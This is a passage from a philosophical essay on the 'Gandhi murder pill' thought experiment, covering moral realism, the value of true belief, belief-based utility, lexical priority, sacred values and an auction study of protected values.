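A pill that convinces Gandhi that killing is fine doesn't make killing fine. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an online encyclopedia entry, treats this as a point any account of morality should preserve. Its example is a pill that would make a person think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. The person shouldn't reason that the pill is a great one to take because it will make the murders all right.

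A moral realist thinks that some acts are wrong whatever anyone's attitudes to them. On this view, the pill would give Gandhi a false belief, much as another drug might make him think there were seven apples on a table with six. He can object to being mistaken as well as to the deaths. But he has to admit that he might be mistaken already, in which case the pill would happen to correct him.

Someone who grounds morality in attitudes has to be more careful, because if "wrong" just meant "what I disapprove of at the time", killing would stop being wrong for Gandhi as soon as the pill took effect. Arbital avoids this by tying the word to the attitudes he has when he considers the offer. What is right is whatever he would arrive at from his present way of making decisions if he knew more, considered more arguments and understood himself better. A later Gandhi who wanted to kill would want something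 other than what is right by that standard. The theory still starts from his attitudes, but Arbital counts it as a kind of realism because a person can be wrong about where such reflection would lead him.

R. M. Hare held another attitude-based view, that saying something matters expresses one's concern about it. Parfit (2006) replies in *Normativity* that a person can also mean that everyone has reason to care about the thing, whether or not they do. Even so, someone who agrees with Hare can refuse the pill. Gandhi's disapproval of killing, like his wish that nobody ever die by violence, can apply to times when he no longer disapproves of it.

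So the realist and both of these opponents can refuse the pill for the sake of the victims. They differ over whether a Gandhi who has taken it is mistaken. The realist will say that he is. On Arbital's theory, it depends on how much the pill changes. If it changes one opinion and leaves his other attitudes alone, further reflection might lead him back to pacifism, in which case he is mistaken about what his own standard requires. If it replaces everything he would reason from, he is no longer asking the same question when he asks what is right. He has stopped caring about what the earlier Gandhi called right, but that doesn't mean he has a false belief about it.

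They may also differ over what he has reason to do afterwards. On the theories Parfit calls desire-based, a person's reasons all come from what he now wants, or would now want after informed deliberation. If the pill changed Gandhi's desires so thoroughly that no deliberation would revive his concern for other people, such a theory would give him no reason to care about his victims. Parfit thinks this is a serious fault. He holds that the nature of someone's suffering gives us a reason to want it to end, even if we don't care. On his view, Gandhi would have the same reasons to spare people after taking the pill as before, but he would no longer respond to those reasons.

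### Wanting this belief and wanting the truth

Gandhi might want to believe that killing is wrong, whatever the truth about it. Or he might want to believe the truth about killing, and at present think that it is wrong. Either man would turn down a pill that would convince him that killing is fine. Other pills can separate them:

| Pill | Wants to believe that killing is wrong, whatever the truth | Wants to believe the truth about killing |
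|---|---|---|
| Convinces him that killing is fine | Refuses | Refuses |
| Makes him unable to doubt that killing is wrong | Accepts | Usually refuses |
| Gives him whatever belief about killing is true | Refuses, unless he is sure that it would change nothing | Accepts |

The second row says "usually" because a man who cares only about truth may have more to fear from propaganda than from his own errors. Suppose he is 95 per cent confident that killing is wrong. If he is right, there is a 10 per cent chance that propaganda will talk him out of it. If he is wrong, there is a 50 per cent chance that honest argument will correct him. His chances of ending up with a true belief are then:

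- With the pill that removes doubt: 0.95
- Without it: (0.95 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.88

He should take the pill if he only wants to be right. If the chance of falling for propaganda were 1 per cent, he would have about a 97 per cent chance of being right without the pill, so he should refuse it. He may also refuse it in the first case if he wants to *know* that killing is wrong, not just have a true belief about it, because someone who would keep believing something no matter what he learned hardly seems to know it.

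The pill in the third row gives a clearer result. A man who refuses it can't be acting out of love of truth. But his motive needn't be vanity, since he may fear what he would do if killing turned out to be sometimes permissible. To find out whether someone wants the belief for its own sake, we can offer the pill to the paralysed man.

### True belief as good in itself

A man who wants the truth may think that true belief is good in itself. The usual argument compares two lives that feel the same. Two men die happy, each believing that his wife loved him and his friends respected him. One was right, but the other's wife and friends despised him and hid it perfectly. Most people would rather have the first man's life, although neither man ever felt the difference. But the first man also had love and respect, which may partly explain the preference. If both men were despised and only one knew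 it, he would probably have been miserable, and many people would prefer the life of the man who was deceived. So the comparison gives some support to the view that true belief is good in itself, without showing that it is worth much.

The main doubt about valuing every true belief concerns trivial truths. A person could acquire a true belief that nobody has ever had by counting the grains in a handful of sand, but it is hard to see what good that would do. If every true belief had even a little worth, someone who spent her life memorising old telephone directories might accumulate more worth than someone with a few deep friendships.

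One reply is that some truths are worth much more than others. Ross, who counted knowledge among the goods, thought that knowing general principles was more valuable than knowing isolated facts. Another reply is that we needn't collect true beliefs, but any belief we do have is better if it is true. On that view, miscounting sand is bad even though there is nothing good about counting it.

Either reply would let Gandhi say that he loses something if he stops believing a truth about killing, since that truth is a general principle and he will almost certainly have some belief about it. But the first reply leaves open why a truth about killing is more important than one about sand. If it is more important only because lives depend on it, his true belief may be just a means to saving them. We can test the paralysed man's attitude by offering him one pill that will make him wrong for an hour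 about the number of grains in a jar, and another that will make him wrong about murder. If he minds only the second, he doesn't object to error as such.

Even if true belief is very valuable, its value can't justify keeping a belief regardless of the evidence. That value counts in favour of believing that killing is wrong only if killing is wrong.

### How economists count beliefs

In the penicillin calculation, the man's beliefs supplied the probabilities, and only his sister's survival had utility. Molnar and Loewenstein (2022), in *Thoughts and Players*, describe this as the mainstream view in economics, in which beliefs inform decisions but have no utility of their own. They consider it a century-long departure from an older view that people also get utility directly from their beliefs about their own worth and prospects. Recent work on *belief-based utility* returns to the older view.

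*Belief-Based Utility* (2018), a set of lecture slides, puts the change in symbols. In the usual theory, a person's utility is U(*c*), where *c* is what happens to him. In the newer theory, it is U(*c*, *p*), where *p* is what he believes. Someone with this kind of utility function may care about his beliefs even when no decision depends on them.

The difference affects whether people want information. Suppose Gandhi thinks there is an even chance that he would have become a murderer if he had grown up in a violent home. A perfectly reliable test would tell him. Nothing he does will depend on the result, so on the usual theory he has no reason to take the test or to avoid it. But suppose his belief affects his comfort, which is 10 if he is sure he would have stayed peaceful, 0 if he is sure he wouldn't have, and 7 if he thinks the chances are even.

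- Don't take the test: 7
- Take the test: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5

He would rather not know. If even odds gave him a comfort of only 3, because uncertainty tormented him, he would take the test. If they gave him exactly 5, his comfort would rise in proportion to probability and he would be indifferent, as the usual theory predicts. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Belief-Based Utility*, a summary of a project by Russell Golman and George Loewenstein, lists both seeking and avoiding information among the possible effects. It adds that people cherish their beliefs, defend them when they seem threatened, and can be hostile to those who believe otherwise.

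In *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed a model of this kind for beliefs about one's own character, such as "I am a peaceful man". They assume that people don't fully know their own deepest values and later judge those values partly by what they remember doing. A person who gives to charity is therefore also leaving himself evidence that he is generous.

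In the model, a person starts with some sense of whether he cares a lot or a little about something, such as his faith or his honesty. He then decides whether to make a sacrifice for it. Later he may forget how he felt and have to infer it from what he did. If people who care a lot are more likely to make the sacrifice, having made it is welcome evidence that he does. He may therefore sacrifice more than the cause alone would justify. This motive is strongest when he is unsure of his character, since someone already certain of it learns little from one more good deed.

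Bénabou and Tirole also use the model to explain taboos on thoughts. If a man asks how much he could get for betraying a friend, he gives himself evidence that he might do it. He may therefore refuse to hear the price, even though hearing it wouldn't commit him to anything. A pacifist who is offered the murder pill and won't listen to the terms might have the same motive.

Bénabou and Tirole allow for two motives for keeping such a belief, and whether the belief is an end or a means depends on which one we put into the model. A man may resist temptation better if he thinks of himself as honest, which makes the belief a means to behaving well. Or he may enjoy thinking well of himself, in which case the belief contributes to his utility directly. This second motive comes closer to valuing the belief for its own sake, but it may still be a desire for the pleasant feeling. Mill's reply about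 the pleasure of being virtuous therefore applies here, as does the test of whether the man would mind the loss while he slept. Under either motive, good deeds that require sacrifice are partly a means to the belief.

Neither motive requires the belief to be true. A man who wants to think well of himself gets what he wants even if he is deceived, as long as he doesn't find out. "I am a peaceful man" is a different belief from "killing is wrong", though a person can easily defend one for the sake of the other. If Gandhi has spent forty years refusing to fight, evidence that fighting would have saved lives threatens his opinion of those years as well as his opinion of fighting.

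### Telling loyalty from refusal to look

Gandhi can reasonably protect a belief from anything that would change it just as readily if it were true as if it were false, such as a pill, a bribe, a threat or a hypnotist. He shouldn't protect it from anything that is more likely to change it if it is false, as arguments, experiments and witnesses usually are. Arbital relies on a similar distinction between valid arguments and things that merely change our minds, such as a rotating pattern that hacks the viewer's brain.

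The rule is easiest to apply to the factual beliefs behind Gandhi's pacifism. Suppose he is 95 per cent confident that armed resistance usually costs more lives than it saves, and a historian offers to show him her records. He thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they contain strong evidence against him if he is right, and a 60 per cent chance if he is wrong. If he finds such evidence, the odds that he is right fall from 19:1 to 19:6, a probability of about 76 per cent. He should still think he is probably right, but with less confidence. A pill that would convince him of the opposite works equally well whether he is right or wrong, so its effect on him would not be evidence either way, and he loses no evidence by refusing it.

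Saul Kripke raised a puzzle that seems to justify ignoring the historian. If Gandhi knows that he is right, then any evidence against him must be misleading, so he might as well decide now to ignore it. Gilbert Harman answered that new evidence can make a person lose knowledge. Gandhi may know today that he is right and no longer know it once he has seen the records, and he can't then dismiss them on the basis of what he used to know.

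The rule also applies to how he got the belief. Suppose he learns that his pacifism came from a pill someone slipped into his tea. The pill would have made him a pacifist whether or not pacifism was correct, so he can't treat his conviction as evidence for it. If he refused an antidote, he would be protecting the pill's effect. Charlie, the depressed man who refused a cure for fear of acquiring a delusion, has the same problem if his illness would have made him think life terrible no matter how his life was going.

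Loyalty doesn't require him to hear every argument immediately. He has limited time, and a man with a gun in his hand and an enemy in front of him is badly placed to reconsider whether killing is wrong. Like the juror, he can wait until he is more likely to judge well. But he should be able to say when he will consider the arguments, and he shouldn't keep postponing it each time the day arrives.

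A pacifist who refuses to look at the evidence will often apply different standards to the two sides. He checks every footnote in a book that defends war but repeats stories of successful non-violence without checking them. He may decide that the historian's records are worthless before he knows what is in them. He may let a drug or a crowd's enthusiasm strengthen his belief but object to the same influences when they favor the other side. He can't name anything that would change his mind, even about the factual claims. And he may become more confident after refusing to read evidence, as though he had answered it.

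## Counting the preference in a utility function

Suppose Gandhi still minds the prospect of wanting to kill, apart from any deaths it would cause. He then has to decide how much this should count when someone offers him something in return for taking the pill.

### A weight for wanting to kill

A utility function can take account of his objection, even though his own desires determine the scores, because expected utility theory doesn't restrict what an outcome can include. Its axioms only require an agent's preferences to be consistent. For example, an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, whatever A, B and C are. Leonard Savage, who gave one of the standard versions of the theory in 1954, counted anything that may happen to a person as a consequence, so coming to want something counts too. In Richard Jeffrey's version, agents have preferences among propositions, and "I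 will want to kill someone next year" is as much a proposition as "it will rain next year".

Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* (2023) that decision theorists have usually assumed that preferences stay fixed. This assumption simplifies the agent, but he can still have preferences about what he will want later. Likewise, Everitt and colleagues assumed that their agents were indifferent to self-modification as such, but the theory doesn't require this indifference.

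We can therefore write Gandhi's utility as

U = V − *w* × D

V is the value of everything else that happens, with each death counting as −100. D is 1 if he comes to want to kill and 0 if he doesn't. The weight *w* is how much he minds wanting to kill when it has no consequences.

To find *w*, we can ask Gandhi to choose between a day in the locked cell wanting to kill and some chance that a stranger will die. If he is indifferent when that chance is 5 per cent, *w* is 5, and if he is indifferent at 50 per cent, *w* is 50. Anyone who claims a high *w* is therefore saying he would let a stranger face a high risk of death to avoid wanting to kill. We learn from this what Gandhi prefers, but he could still conclude that he ought to care less about wanting to kill.

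The weight *w* shouldn't include Gandhi's separate objection to choosing violence, because that objection doesn't depend on what he would want after swallowing the pill. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) models concerns about the act of choosing and shows that they too fit within expected utility theory. In the model, a choice's score is the ideal value of the chosen option minus that of a reference option on the same menu. Suppose refusing the pill has an ideal value of 10 for Gandhi and accepting it has a value of 0. If he compares his choice with the best option available, refusing scores 0 and accepting scores −10, so he can feel guilt but not pride. If he compares it with the worst option, refusing scores 10 and accepting scores 0. Having no choice scores 0 either way, so being offered the pill and refusing it raises his score only under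 the second comparison.

### Charging for the same deaths twice

Suppose the pill is certain to make Gandhi want to kill, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that he will then kill one person. In return, a donor will give his hospital some equipment that he values at 15. If *w* is zero, he should accept:

- The equipment: +15
- The risk of a death: 0.1 × −100 = −10
- Total: +5

But Gandhi may feel that this leaves out his commitment to non-violence, which he would also be giving up. He subtracts another 10 for that, gets −5 and refuses. He says the commitment is worth 10 because it prevents an expected loss of 10. But he has already subtracted that loss, so his refusal is a mistake.

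The man with the sick sister would make the same mistake if he gave penicillin its own utility for being a life-saving drug. Penicillin raises her chance of living by 0.6, and her life counts as 1, so the drug is already worth 0.6 to him. If he added another 0.6 for its usefulness, it would be worth 1.2, more than the life it might save.

Gandhi's refusal could be justified if he objects to wanting to kill in itself, apart from any deaths it causes. If *w* is the weight of that objection, the total is 5 − *w*, so he should refuse only if *w* is greater than 5. We can vary the risk to tell whether he has such an objection or is counting the deaths twice. The table gives the lowest payment that each kind of pacifist would accept.

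| Chance that he kills one person | Counts deaths once, *w* = 0 | Counts deaths twice, *w* = 0 | Counts deaths once, *w* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| 20 per cent | 20 | 40 | 28 |

At a 10 per cent risk, the last two pacifists both turn down a payment of 15. But with no risk, the one who counts deaths twice will take the pill without payment, while the other still wants 8. Each time the risk rises by 10 percentage points, the first raises his price by 20 and the second by 10.

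A pacifist who especially objects to killing by his own hand could have the same prices as the one who counts deaths twice. If he minds doing the killing as much as he minds the death, each killing is a loss of 200 to him. We can tell the two men apart by offering them both a job as an armed guard, with a 10 per cent chance of having to shoot someone dead and no pill. The man who objects to killing will want at least 20 to take it. The man who counted deaths twice will want only 10, because the job doesn't threaten his commitment to non-violence, so he counts the possible death only once.

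V may already include losses other than deaths. If the desire would make Gandhi miserable or end his work as a peacemaker, he should count those losses in V and leave them out of *w*. He can also make the opposite error. To avoid counting deaths twice, he might set *w* to zero because the calculation already covers the harm, but he may also mind the desire itself, which the calculation leaves out.

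### Whether a new desire makes up for the old one

So far, the calculation leaves out the desires that the pill would create. Suppose the pill also makes Gandhi glad to be a man who wants to kill. He would then have exactly the desires he wanted to have, and might be more satisfied with his character than he is now. To know what is best for him, we have to ask whether the new satisfaction makes up for the loss of the old.

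The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would remove his love of his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. It would leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would make him more satisfied over his lifetime. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay on an online forum, replaces these new interests with reading about science, which makes it harder to dismiss the pill out of contempt for television. If only lifetime satisfaction matters, Arneson should take the pill and abandon his family for reading about science. John Rawls objected that theories that count only satisfaction turn us into "bare persons", who would drop any loyalty for a more satisfying life.

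Two other cases in the essay make the same difficulty clearer. Parfit imagined giving someone a lifetime's supply of an addictive drug. Each morning she intensely desires an injection and takes one at once. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful. Suppose each satisfied craving counts for 5 and her regret at being an addict subtracts 1 a day. According to a theory that adds up satisfied desires, the drug makes each day of her life better by 4, yet hardly anyone would welcome it. Dale Dorsey's example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the final test. She could instead take a pill that makes her prefer to stay a pilot. Either way she gets what she wants, but Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to become an astronaut.

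The essay concludes that Arneson's pill would be worse for him if he prefers to keep his attachments. A man who ignores tomorrow's hangover will have a headache tomorrow whether or not he cares about it tonight, whereas if Arneson refuses the pill, there will never be anyone with a frustrated passion for reading about science. The essay therefore favours a *preference-affecting view*, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but there is no value in creating a preference in order to satisfy it. Some philosophers similarly hold that we have reason to make people happy, but no reason to create more people just because they would be happy.

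Even if Arneson were glad he had taken the pill and refused to go back, that wouldn't show which life is better for him. If a second pill restored his old attachments, he might return to his family and call the first pill a mistake, so his approval would depend on which pill he had taken last.

A harder case for the preference-affecting view is a listless man who could come to love music. The view doesn't count the pleasure he would take in satisfying the new desire. He would usually have another reason to learn, since most bored people already want to be less bored. But if he doesn't want that, the view implies that he loses nothing by never caring about anything more than he does now, which is hard to believe when he could have had a much richer life.

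Arneson drew a different conclusion. He thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The essay replies that we would then have no reason, for the friend's sake, to keep the pill from him. It also considers a compromise in which new satisfactions count, but only a gain above some threshold can justify replacing a person's desires against his will. This would explain why a slightly happier life doesn't justify abandoning one's family, but it doesn't settle how large the threshold is.

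Gandhi's answer can depend on which of these views he accepts. With a *w* of 8, the offer of hospital equipment comes to 5 − 8 = −3. If he gave his future satisfaction with his murderous character a value of 4, the total would be +1 and he would take the pill. On the preference-affecting view he shouldn't add the 4, because the desire it satisfies exists only if he accepts. And if he objects to becoming a man who wants to kill, the prospect of enjoying it is unlikely to reassure him.

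### How people might choose their own preferences

Economists have usually avoided these questions by taking preferences as given. *What preferences do you want?*, a commentary from the American Institute for Economic Research, points out that nobody thinks this assumption is literally true, and that people sometimes try to develop the preferences they want to have. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption. In its model, people choose their worldview for the next period, and that worldview determines how they judge their experiences and what they do.

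People in the model give some weight to their present worldview and some to the one they are considering. Bernheim and colleagues call a person's willingness to use the new worldview *mindset flexibility*. If λ is the weight on the present worldview, a future action scores

(1 − λ) × its value on the new worldview + λ × its value on the present one

Someone with λ = 0 cares only about how satisfied they will be, like the hedonistic agent who rewrites his own utility function, while someone with λ = 1 judges everything by what they value now. Most people presumably fall somewhere in between.

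Suppose a pacifist could become a warrior, and the two worldviews rate the two ways of life like this:

| Worldview | Peaceful life | Violent life |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | 10 | 0 |
| Warrior | 2 | 14 |

If he stays a pacifist, he will live peacefully, which scores 10 whatever λ is. If he becomes a warrior, he will live violently, which scores 14 × (1 − λ). He becomes a warrior when λ is 0.2, because that scores 11.2, but stays a pacifist when λ is 0.5, because becoming a warrior then scores only 7. The two options score the same when λ is 2/7, or about 0.29.

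Bernheim and colleagues prove that a person with a high enough λ will keep a worldview if its best action has a higher value under that worldview than under any other. The pacifist's worldview meets this condition, because he gives the peaceful life 10 and the warrior gives it only 2. But if the warrior enjoyed even a peaceful life more than the pacifist does, and gave it 12, no λ below 1 would keep the pacifist from eventually changing. He could make his peaceful life more enjoyable by adopting a little of the warrior's outlook, and in the model he would gradually become a warrior.

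Outside pressure can also change people permanently. In the original example, if a government banned the peaceful life for long enough, the pacifist would do better to adopt the warrior's worldview at once than to spend years hating what he had to do. He would keep that worldview after the ban ended. A conscript who comes to love soldiering and re-enlists would be an example.

The scores so far don't include an objection to wanting to kill. We can add one by having the pacifist subtract *w* from the value he gives the warrior's life. The warrior doesn't mind wanting to kill, so the subtraction affects only the pacifist's share of the score. With λ at 0.2, converting scores 11.2 − 0.2*w*, and he stays a pacifist only if *w* is more than 6. If *w* counted in full, anything above 1.2 would be enough. A flexible person therefore has to mind a great deal about his future desires before this changes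 his choice.

The model describes how people might come to have their preferences, not what λ a reasonable person should have. But it does suggest why someone might want to be rigid. When people in the model can also choose their λ, anyone who plans to keep acting on a worldview despite the threat from a more enjoyable one will make himself as inflexible as he can. Similarly, a pacifist who is attracted to the warrior's life might vow never to discuss the pill again.

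### Refusing to put a price on it

A pacifist who makes such a vow might be giving his peaceful will absolute priority, or he might be refusing to consider the pill. He doesn't seem to be using a very large *w*.

If he gives absolute priority to not wanting to kill, he chooses the option least likely to make him want to kill. He considers lives only if those chances are exactly equal. This rule still lets him compare options, and he can apply it to any offer.

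A constraint, by contrast, removes some options before a person compares the rest. Raz discussed one source of such constraints in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that someone who treats friendship as exchangeable for money is not capable of friendship, because refusing to make the comparison is part of being a friend. This doesn't mean that a friendship is worth more than any sum. A man who agrees to drop his friend for £10,000 destroys the friendship by treating it as something to sell.

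Raz's argument applies well to a Gandhi who would accept a new car in return for taking a pill that makes him want to kill, since we would doubt that he had ever hated killing. It applies less well if he takes the pill to save a village, since he may do it because he hates people being killed. The pill would still end his peaceful will, but his willingness to take it wouldn't show that he never had one.

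Frankfurt described a different kind of constraint. Some actions are unthinkable for a person, meaning he can't bring himself to do them even if he believes he has good reasons to. One of his examples is a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and then finds that she can't go through with it, even though she hasn't discovered a new reason that outweighs the others. Frankfurt thought that limits like these help make people who they are.

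If taking the pill is unthinkable for Gandhi, he has no decision to make about it and can apply expected utility to his remaining options. But his inability to take the pill doesn't show that refusing it is right. A surgeon might be unable to cut into her own son when nobody else could save him, and still wish she could. Gandhi could feel the same about the pill if a thousand people would otherwise die.

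Katsafanas (2022), in *Philosophy of Devotion*, combines several such features in an account of sacred values. A sacred value meets three conditions:

- It is *inviolable*: its holder may not sacrifice it for any amount of an ordinary value.
- It is *incontestable*: he may not even contemplate trading it for most or all other values.
- It is *dialectically invulnerable*: he may think about objections to it, but his commitment doesn't depend on how the argument turns out.

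Katsafanas thinks that describing such a value as a very large weight misses what is distinctive about it. He compares the Catholic Church with the philosopher Peter Singer, who both value human life very highly. Singer is willing to weigh one life against other goods, while the Church calls innocent life inviolable. If the Church only gave life a somewhat larger weight, Singer's valuation of a life plus some number of apples would equal the Church's valuation of a life, but knowing that number wouldn't help us understand their disagreement. The Church doesn't treat life as infinitely valuable either. It forbids killing the innocent, but American bishops' guidance allows a patient to forgo treatment that would impose excessive expense on his family.

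This makes a constraint quite different from absolute priority. A pacifist with a constraint refuses to trade away his peaceful will, but he needn't spend his life reducing the chance of losing it. Katsafanas's first condition forbids only sacrifices for ordinary values. If other people's lives are also sacred to Gandhi, the condition allows him to give up his peaceful will to save them, though he may find the choice terrible. The second condition might still forbid him to consider doing so.

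Katsafanas argues that it can be rational to have sacred values. He thinks we can't fully justify the relative weights we give to our most basic commitments, and that people who accept this will become less committed to what they once treated as overriding. They can remain devoted to a value by refusing to let it depend on argument, though he warns that sacred values can lead to fanaticism. He also holds that we have no good justification for choosing one sacred value over another, so his argument, even if it is right, gives Gandhi no more reason to make his own peaceful will sacred than to make the villagers' lives sacred.

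### One chance in a billion

The differences between the three forms are easiest to see when the risk is tiny. Suppose Gandhi can save 1,000 people by delivering medicine. There is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone has tampered with the water he will drink on the way so that it will make him want to kill. He would be locked in a cell by the time it took effect, so nobody else would be at risk.

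If *w* is 50, he should go:

- The risk of wanting to kill: 0.000000001 × 50 = 0.00000005
- The lives saved: 1,000 × 100 = 100,000

*w* would have to be more than 100 trillion to justify staying at home. He would have to think that one man wanting to kill is as bad as a trillion people dying.

If his peaceful will has absolute priority, and he faces no such risk at home, he lets the 1,000 people die. He would do the same if there were a million people, or if the risk were one in a trillion. If staying at home also carries some risk, he has to choose the option with the lower risk, even if the two differ only in the twelfth decimal place. Whether he saves the 1,000 people then depends on whether the water on the road is slightly safer than the water in his kitchen. Their lives would affect his decision only if the two risks were exactly equal, which almost never happens.

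Absolute priority breaks an axiom of expected utility theory called *continuity*. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. The axiom says that a gamble between A and C must be better than B if the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B if it is low enough. In Gandhi's case:

- A: he saves 1,000 people and his desires stay the same.
- B: he saves nobody and his desires stay the same.
- C: he saves 1,000 people and comes to want to kill.

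If he gives his peaceful will absolute priority, he prefers A to B and B to C. He then violates continuity, because he also prefers B to every gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C.

If *w* were infinite, half of it and a billionth of it would both be infinite, so Gandhi would have no reason to prefer a tiny risk of wanting to kill to an even chance of it. He needs two numbers for each option, one for his will and one for the lives, and he has to compare options by the first number, using the second only to break ties. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity can take this form, with as many numbers as there are levels of priority.

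Defenders of absolute priority can therefore say that their preferences are orderly, and that continuity is only a convenience for people who want to put everything on one scale. They may add that nobody should accept any risk of death for a penny. But people who say this will cross a busy road to buy a newspaper, which suggests that few people live by absolute priority, though it doesn't show that absolute priority is irrational.

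The more serious difficulty is explaining what a defender should do about risk. The philosopher Michael Huemer sets out three possible answers and rejects them all in *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, a summary of a paper he published in 2010.

If the right to life had such absolute priority that it forbade any risk of killing, nobody could go near anyone, because there is always some chance of giving the other person a fatal disease. Gandhi could avoid paralysis by choosing the option with the lowest risk, but then he would choose who lives based on differences in the twelfth decimal place of the risk.

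The priority could instead apply only when the loss is certain. Gandhi could then deliver the medicine, but he could also take a pill that was 99.9 per cent likely to make him want to kill. Almost nothing outside a thought experiment is completely certain, so the priority would give his preference almost no protection in practice.

The third possibility is to set a threshold for acceptable risk, such as 5 per cent. Huemer's objection uses two defendants who are each 96 per cent likely to be guilty. Under a 5 per cent threshold, we may punish each of them, because each has only a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. But if their cases are independent, the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 7.84 per cent, which is over the threshold. Whether we may punish both seems to depend on whether we count the two punishments as one action or two.

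A reader who replied to Huemer thought this unfair to people who say only that we must never *knowingly* punish the innocent. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of people knows that some were probably innocent, but she has never sentenced anyone she knew to be innocent. Similarly, someone who knows that he must have some false beliefs doesn't knowingly believe anything false. This reply is plausible, but it changes the theory from a ranking of outcomes, in which less risk is always better, to a rule about what a person may knowingly do.

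Such a rule is a constraint, and it gives a better answer to the case of the medicine. Gandhi isn't trading away his peaceful will when he sets off, because he expects to keep it and gets nothing in return for losing it. He can refuse every offer of the murder pill and still drink the water. The three forms compare as follows, assuming as before that the pill brings a 10 per cent chance of one killing:

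| Form | Pill in return for equipment worth 15 | Pill in return for saving 1,000 people | One-in-a-billion risk while saving 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite weight, *w* = 50 | Refuses (−45) | Accepts (+99,940) | Accepts |
| Absolute priority | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Constraint against trading | Won't consider it | Won't consider it, unless the constraint makes an exception for lives | Accepts |

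The constraint doesn't entirely escape Huemer's problem. If the water were 60 per cent likely to make Gandhi want to kill, it would be hard to say that he was merely taking a risk, and he would have to draw a line somewhere between these figures. The constraint may also conflict with another axiom, *completeness*, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. If Gandhi won't compare his peaceful will with money, he does neither. Many people find this axiom less compelling than the others. Strohmaier and Messerli observe that we wouldn't blame someone for lacking a settled preference between some pairs of films on a streaming service.

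A constraint can therefore be coherent, and it may suit a man who is likely to argue himself into bad bargains. But he needs a reason to adopt it beyond valuing his peaceful will for its own sake. In the formula, he values it that way whenever *w* is greater than zero, and a *w* of 5 counts for only a twentieth as much as a death. Similarly, a man who hums for its own sake may stop for a pound. People can also refuse any price for something they value only for its effects, as a diver forty metres down would for the air hose he needs to breathe.

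## Comparing stated refusals with behaviour

A pacifist can say that no amount of money would make him take the murder pill even if nobody has ever offered him any. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, what people say they would choose, from *revealed preferences*, which we infer from what they do choose. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, note that a community may declare a value infinitely important while its members make choices that contradict this.

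The obvious way to test a stated refusal is to offer the person real money to abandon it. Someone who accepts may still have held the value. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that people who break one of their values may regret what they did rather than revise the value. For example, a vegetarian who eats a bacon sandwich one night may be just as convinced a vegetarian the next morning. A refusal doesn't prove much either if the offer was small or the person had another reason to refuse.

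### An auction of convictions

Researchers can't ethically pay volunteers to kill anyone. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) instead paid them to sign statements that contradicted their values. They reasoned that someone who holds a value sacred won't sign a document denying it, even though the signature isn't binding.

The study had 43 adult participants, 32 of whom did the first three of its four stages in a brain scanner:

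1. They read 124 statements one at a time without choosing between them. These made up 62 opposing pairs, which ranged from drinking Coke or Pepsi to being willing or unwilling to kill an innocent person.
2. They saw each pair together and chose the statement that described them.
3. They said whether, hypothetically, they would accept any amount of money to give up what they had chosen. Someone who had chosen belief in God had to consider disavowing it for the rest of his life.
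4. They could sell their answers for real money.

Participants learned about the auction only just before it began, so they couldn't plan their earlier answers around it. For each answer, they could opt out or name a price between $1 and $100. They then rolled two ten-sided dice for each answer they had priced, and if the roll was higher than their price, they sold the answer for the amount rolled. At the end, they signed a printout of their statements in which each answer they had sold was replaced by its opposite.

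This kind of auction gives people a reason to name their true price. Suppose a Coke drinker would sign the Pepsi statement for as little as $30. If he asks for $60 and rolls 45, he misses a deal he would have accepted. If he asks for $10 and rolls 20, he has to sign for less than his minimum.

On average, participants put a price on 58.6 per cent of their answers, or about 36 of the 62. One person priced only five, and at least one priced them all. Most responses were either $1 or a refusal to sell, and the prices in between became less common as they rose towards $100. The answers that the fewest people would sell were about the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives.

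Between 6 and 14 months later, 28 of the 32 people who had been scanned made the choices again. They were 96.4 per cent consistent on the values they had refused to sell, and less consistent on the others. They also explained how they had decided, citing right and wrong for 73.2 per cent of the refused items and 27.8 per cent of the items they had priced.

For every pair of statements, more people offered to sell their answer in the auction than had said in the hypothetical stage that they would accept money. This is weaker evidence that people overstate their refusals than it appears, because the hypothetical question was about giving up a belief or a way of behaving, while the auction required only a signature. A woman who would never abandon God might sign a false statement about God for $50 and give the money to her church.

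### What a refusal cost

A participant's final payment was the average over all his answers, sold and unsold. If an unsold answer counted as zero, keeping one answer out of the auction cost him at most $100 ÷ 62, or $1.61. It cost him about 80 cents on average compared with asking for $1. So a participant who refused to sign that he was willing to kill an innocent person gave up very little. Like the paralysed man's decision to go on itching, his refusal can show that he objects but not how strongly.

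Berns and colleagues accept that $100 may have been too little to buy some answers. They argue that a higher limit would have made no significant difference, because so few people asked for prices near $100. That inference seems weak, because someone whose price was $10,000 could not ask for it and would have opted out along with the people who had no price. *How your brain decides whether to 'sell out'* (Clark, 2012), Emory University's account of the study, quotes Berns as saying that the team considered a value sacred to anyone who refused money for it. Under that definition, a value is sacred both to someone who would give it up for a new car and to someone who would refuse a billion dollars.

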